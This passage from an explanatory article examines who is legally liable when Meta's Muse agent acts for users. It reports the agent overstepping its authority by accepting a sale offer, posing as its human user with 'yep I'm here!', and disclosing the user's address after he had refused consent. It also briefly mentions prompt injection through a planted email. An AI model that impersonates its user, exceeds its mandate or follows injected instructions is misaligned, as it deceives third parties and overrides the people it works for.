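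The people who report these incidents are not typical users. Robb and Aten write about technology for an audience, and Yue and the founder of Plato work on AI. They may push agents harder than other users do, and they certainly find it easier to get attention when something breaks. The reported cases also leave out failures that nobody noticed. Usman could have gone home thinking that Robb was just rude, and Robb might never have heard about the visit without Muse's own message.

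*AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report that incidents at AI companies number at least in the tens of thousands, most of which caused no known real-world harm. That figure can't be used to estimate any user's risk without a definition of an incident and the number of tasks the agents attempted.

The cases can't show whether an agent is worse than a human assistant either. People also give out addresses they shouldn't and write too many emails, and nobody records how often they do so per thousand errands. A fair test would give an agent and a human assistant the same errands with the same vague instructions.

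A useful incident report would contain the exact instruction, the permission settings at the time, the product version, a log of what the agent did, and what reached other people. Robb's case lacks a public log, which is why the argument about permissions has lasted so long. Calculating an incident rate would also require providers to publish how many tasks of that kind their agents carried out. Outsiders would need a way to report incidents too, though Usman could hardly have reported an AI agent when he thought he was dealing with a man.

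Aviation offers a partial model. American pilots can confidentially report near misses to a system that NASA runs, and reporting gives them some protection against penalties. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't be used to measure how common a mistake is, but they are useful for finding mistakes that keep happening. Agents have an advantage here because their actions leave records whether or not anyone reports them.

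### Did Robb sell the keyboard?

Under agency law, an agent can bind a principal mainly through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority exists when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said and done, that the principal wants the act done. Apparent authority exists when the other party reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent may make the deal. For example, a shop that puts someone behind its counter must usually honour the price that person quotes, even if the manager has privately forbidden discounts.

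Whether Muse had actual authority to accept the offer is arguable. Robb allowed replies, and accepting an offer is a bigger step than replying. Someone who hires an estate agent to find a buyer hasn't usually authorised the agent to sign the sale. But Meta had advertised that Muse could "negotiate on their behalf", as quoted in the Winnipeg Free Press article *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), and for an item as cheap as a keyboard, people normally expect whoever negotiates to be able to accept an offer.

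Apparent authority fits the case badly because Usman thought the seller was typing, so he had no belief about an agent's powers. A court might reach the same result more directly by holding Robb to messages from an account on which he had switched on automatic replies.

American law may not treat Muse as an agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, says that a computer program can't be an agent. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody foresaw. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's assistant when it decided who had accessed Amazon's computers. Treating programs this way is harsher on users than agency law would be, since an employer can sometimes escape a deal by showing that an employee had no authority to make it, but a user can't make that argument about an instrument.

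Statutes support the same conclusion. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Such a program can form a contract with a person or another program, and a contract between two programs can stand even if no individual knew of it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds the condition that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind. Ontario, where Robb lives, also recognises contracts that people make with electronic agents.

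Under these rules, Robb probably did sell the keyboard. If the agreed price was $60 and Usman had to pay $90 for a similar one, Robb might owe him the $30 difference, a sum nobody would go to court over. The same reasoning would apply to a more expensive item, such as a car.

The weak point is attribution. The legislators of 1999 had in mind programs that follow their users' settings, such as one that reorders stock when it runs low. Robb never set a rule to accept $60. A model running on a Meta computer inferred one from a button and a form. The uniform act's drafters noted that programs might one day act autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt. The act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another person's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. That could have helped Usman if he had typed $600 instead of $60, but it doesn't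 obviously help someone whose own agent made the mistake.

### Who answers for "yep I'm here"

The best-known ruling on false statements by a chatbot was against Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

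California later passed a similar law. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

So Muse won't be held responsible. That leaves Robb and Meta, and the Air Canada ruling doesn't settle which of them is responsible, because the airline both ran the chatbot and had a duty to check what it told customers. Robb didn't write "yep I'm here!" and had little reason to expect it. A negligence claim against him would need to show that he was careless, and misreading an ambiguous button is not very careless. The claim would be stronger if he had left Muse in charge of his messages after the first incident and another buyer had made the trip.

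Meta's terms hold users responsible for the agent's actions, Reuters reports. That term can affect a dispute between Meta and Robb, though consumer law may limit it. It doesn't bind Usman, who wasn't using Muse. He could try to sue Meta, but courts seldom compensate people for a wasted evening when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged.

Mark Zuckerberg has argued against industry-wide safety standards, saying that customers' trust and legal risk already give companies reasons to build safe products. Trust is a real reason, but legal risk is a weaker one than it sounds if the terms pass that risk to the customer and the typical loss is too small to sue over.

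Robb's own complaint, about the address, is perhaps the strongest. Under Canada's federal privacy law, consent is valid only if it is reasonable to expect that the person would understand what they are agreeing to and the consequences. A regulator could reasonably ask whether "Allow Always" meets that standard, and Meta's reported promise to make the choice clearer suggests that it had doubts too. If Robb's account is accurate, the five later disclosures would be even harder to defend, because he had explicitly refused consent by then.

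Product liability helps less. It mostly covers injury and damage to property, and a leaked address is neither. From 9 December 2026, new European Union rules extend it to software and to the destruction of personal data that people don't use for work. A European whose agent deleted years of family mail might then have a claim, if the loss had a measurable cost. Robb would still have no claim under those rules.

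### Purchases the user did not want

No money seems to have been paid in the keyboard case. When an agent does buy something, the rules on unauthorised payments apply, and they also depend on whether the agent had authority.

American law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person who made the payment had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Suppose a user gives an agent a card to book a $300 hotel room and it books one for $900. If the payment is unauthorised, the user owes at most $50. The bank will probably argue that the user supplied the card for this kind of purchase and, if the user stayed in the room, that the user benefited from the payment. If the bank is right, the user owes $900 unless the hotel gives a refund.

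Debit cards and bank transfers are riskier. If a customer gives someone a card or login, the law generally doesn't protect the customer against that person's payments until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. Whether software or Meta counts as such a person is unsettled.

Prompt injection complicates this. Federal guidance treats a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing login details and then uses them. If a planted email misleads the agent, the customer's own software sends the money, using a login the customer willingly gave it. Banks and customers will presumably disagree about whether that transfer is also unauthorised. A dot's face or fingerprint check avoids most of this disagreement by making the user authorise each payment, but it also makes a bad purchase much harder to dispute.

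Some protection comes from contracts. Link, the payment service that Muse uses, offers cover through an insurer for damage, loss and theft, price drops, returns and refunds, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. The limits range from £250 for returns to £1,000 for the refund guarantee. Because they are in pounds and Muse was then available only in the United States, it was doubtful whether Americans had this cover. None of the categories is for an agent that bought the wrong thing, and the closest, returns, doesn't help with a non-refundable flight.

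### What regulators have done so far

The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law in Britain, published guidance on AI agents in March 2026. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for what its agent says and does to customers, as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. A shop whose agent invents a refund policy should therefore expect to honour it or face enforcement. The guidance wouldn't settle Usman's case, because an individual selling a keyboard isn't a business, but it would apply to Meta's own dealings with Muse's users.

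Those now include people in Britain, where Muse launched on 24 November. The country's data protection regulator issued advice to the public the same day, according to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch*. Such advice can help people choose their settings, but users still have to do the work, and even Robb, who reviews technology for a living, misread the button.

In the United States, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading a multistate investigation of Muse. On 26 November, 96.7 KISS FM reported that Meta had 30 days to answer a formal demand for records. The demand covers how Muse collects data, how it checks that users aren't minors, and whether it builds profiles of people who never signed up, such as a user's friends and family. The last point matters for people in Usman's position, who have no settings to change. The states haven't yet found that Meta broke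 any law, and the reports behind the investigation include the one about the bank balances that may never have existed.
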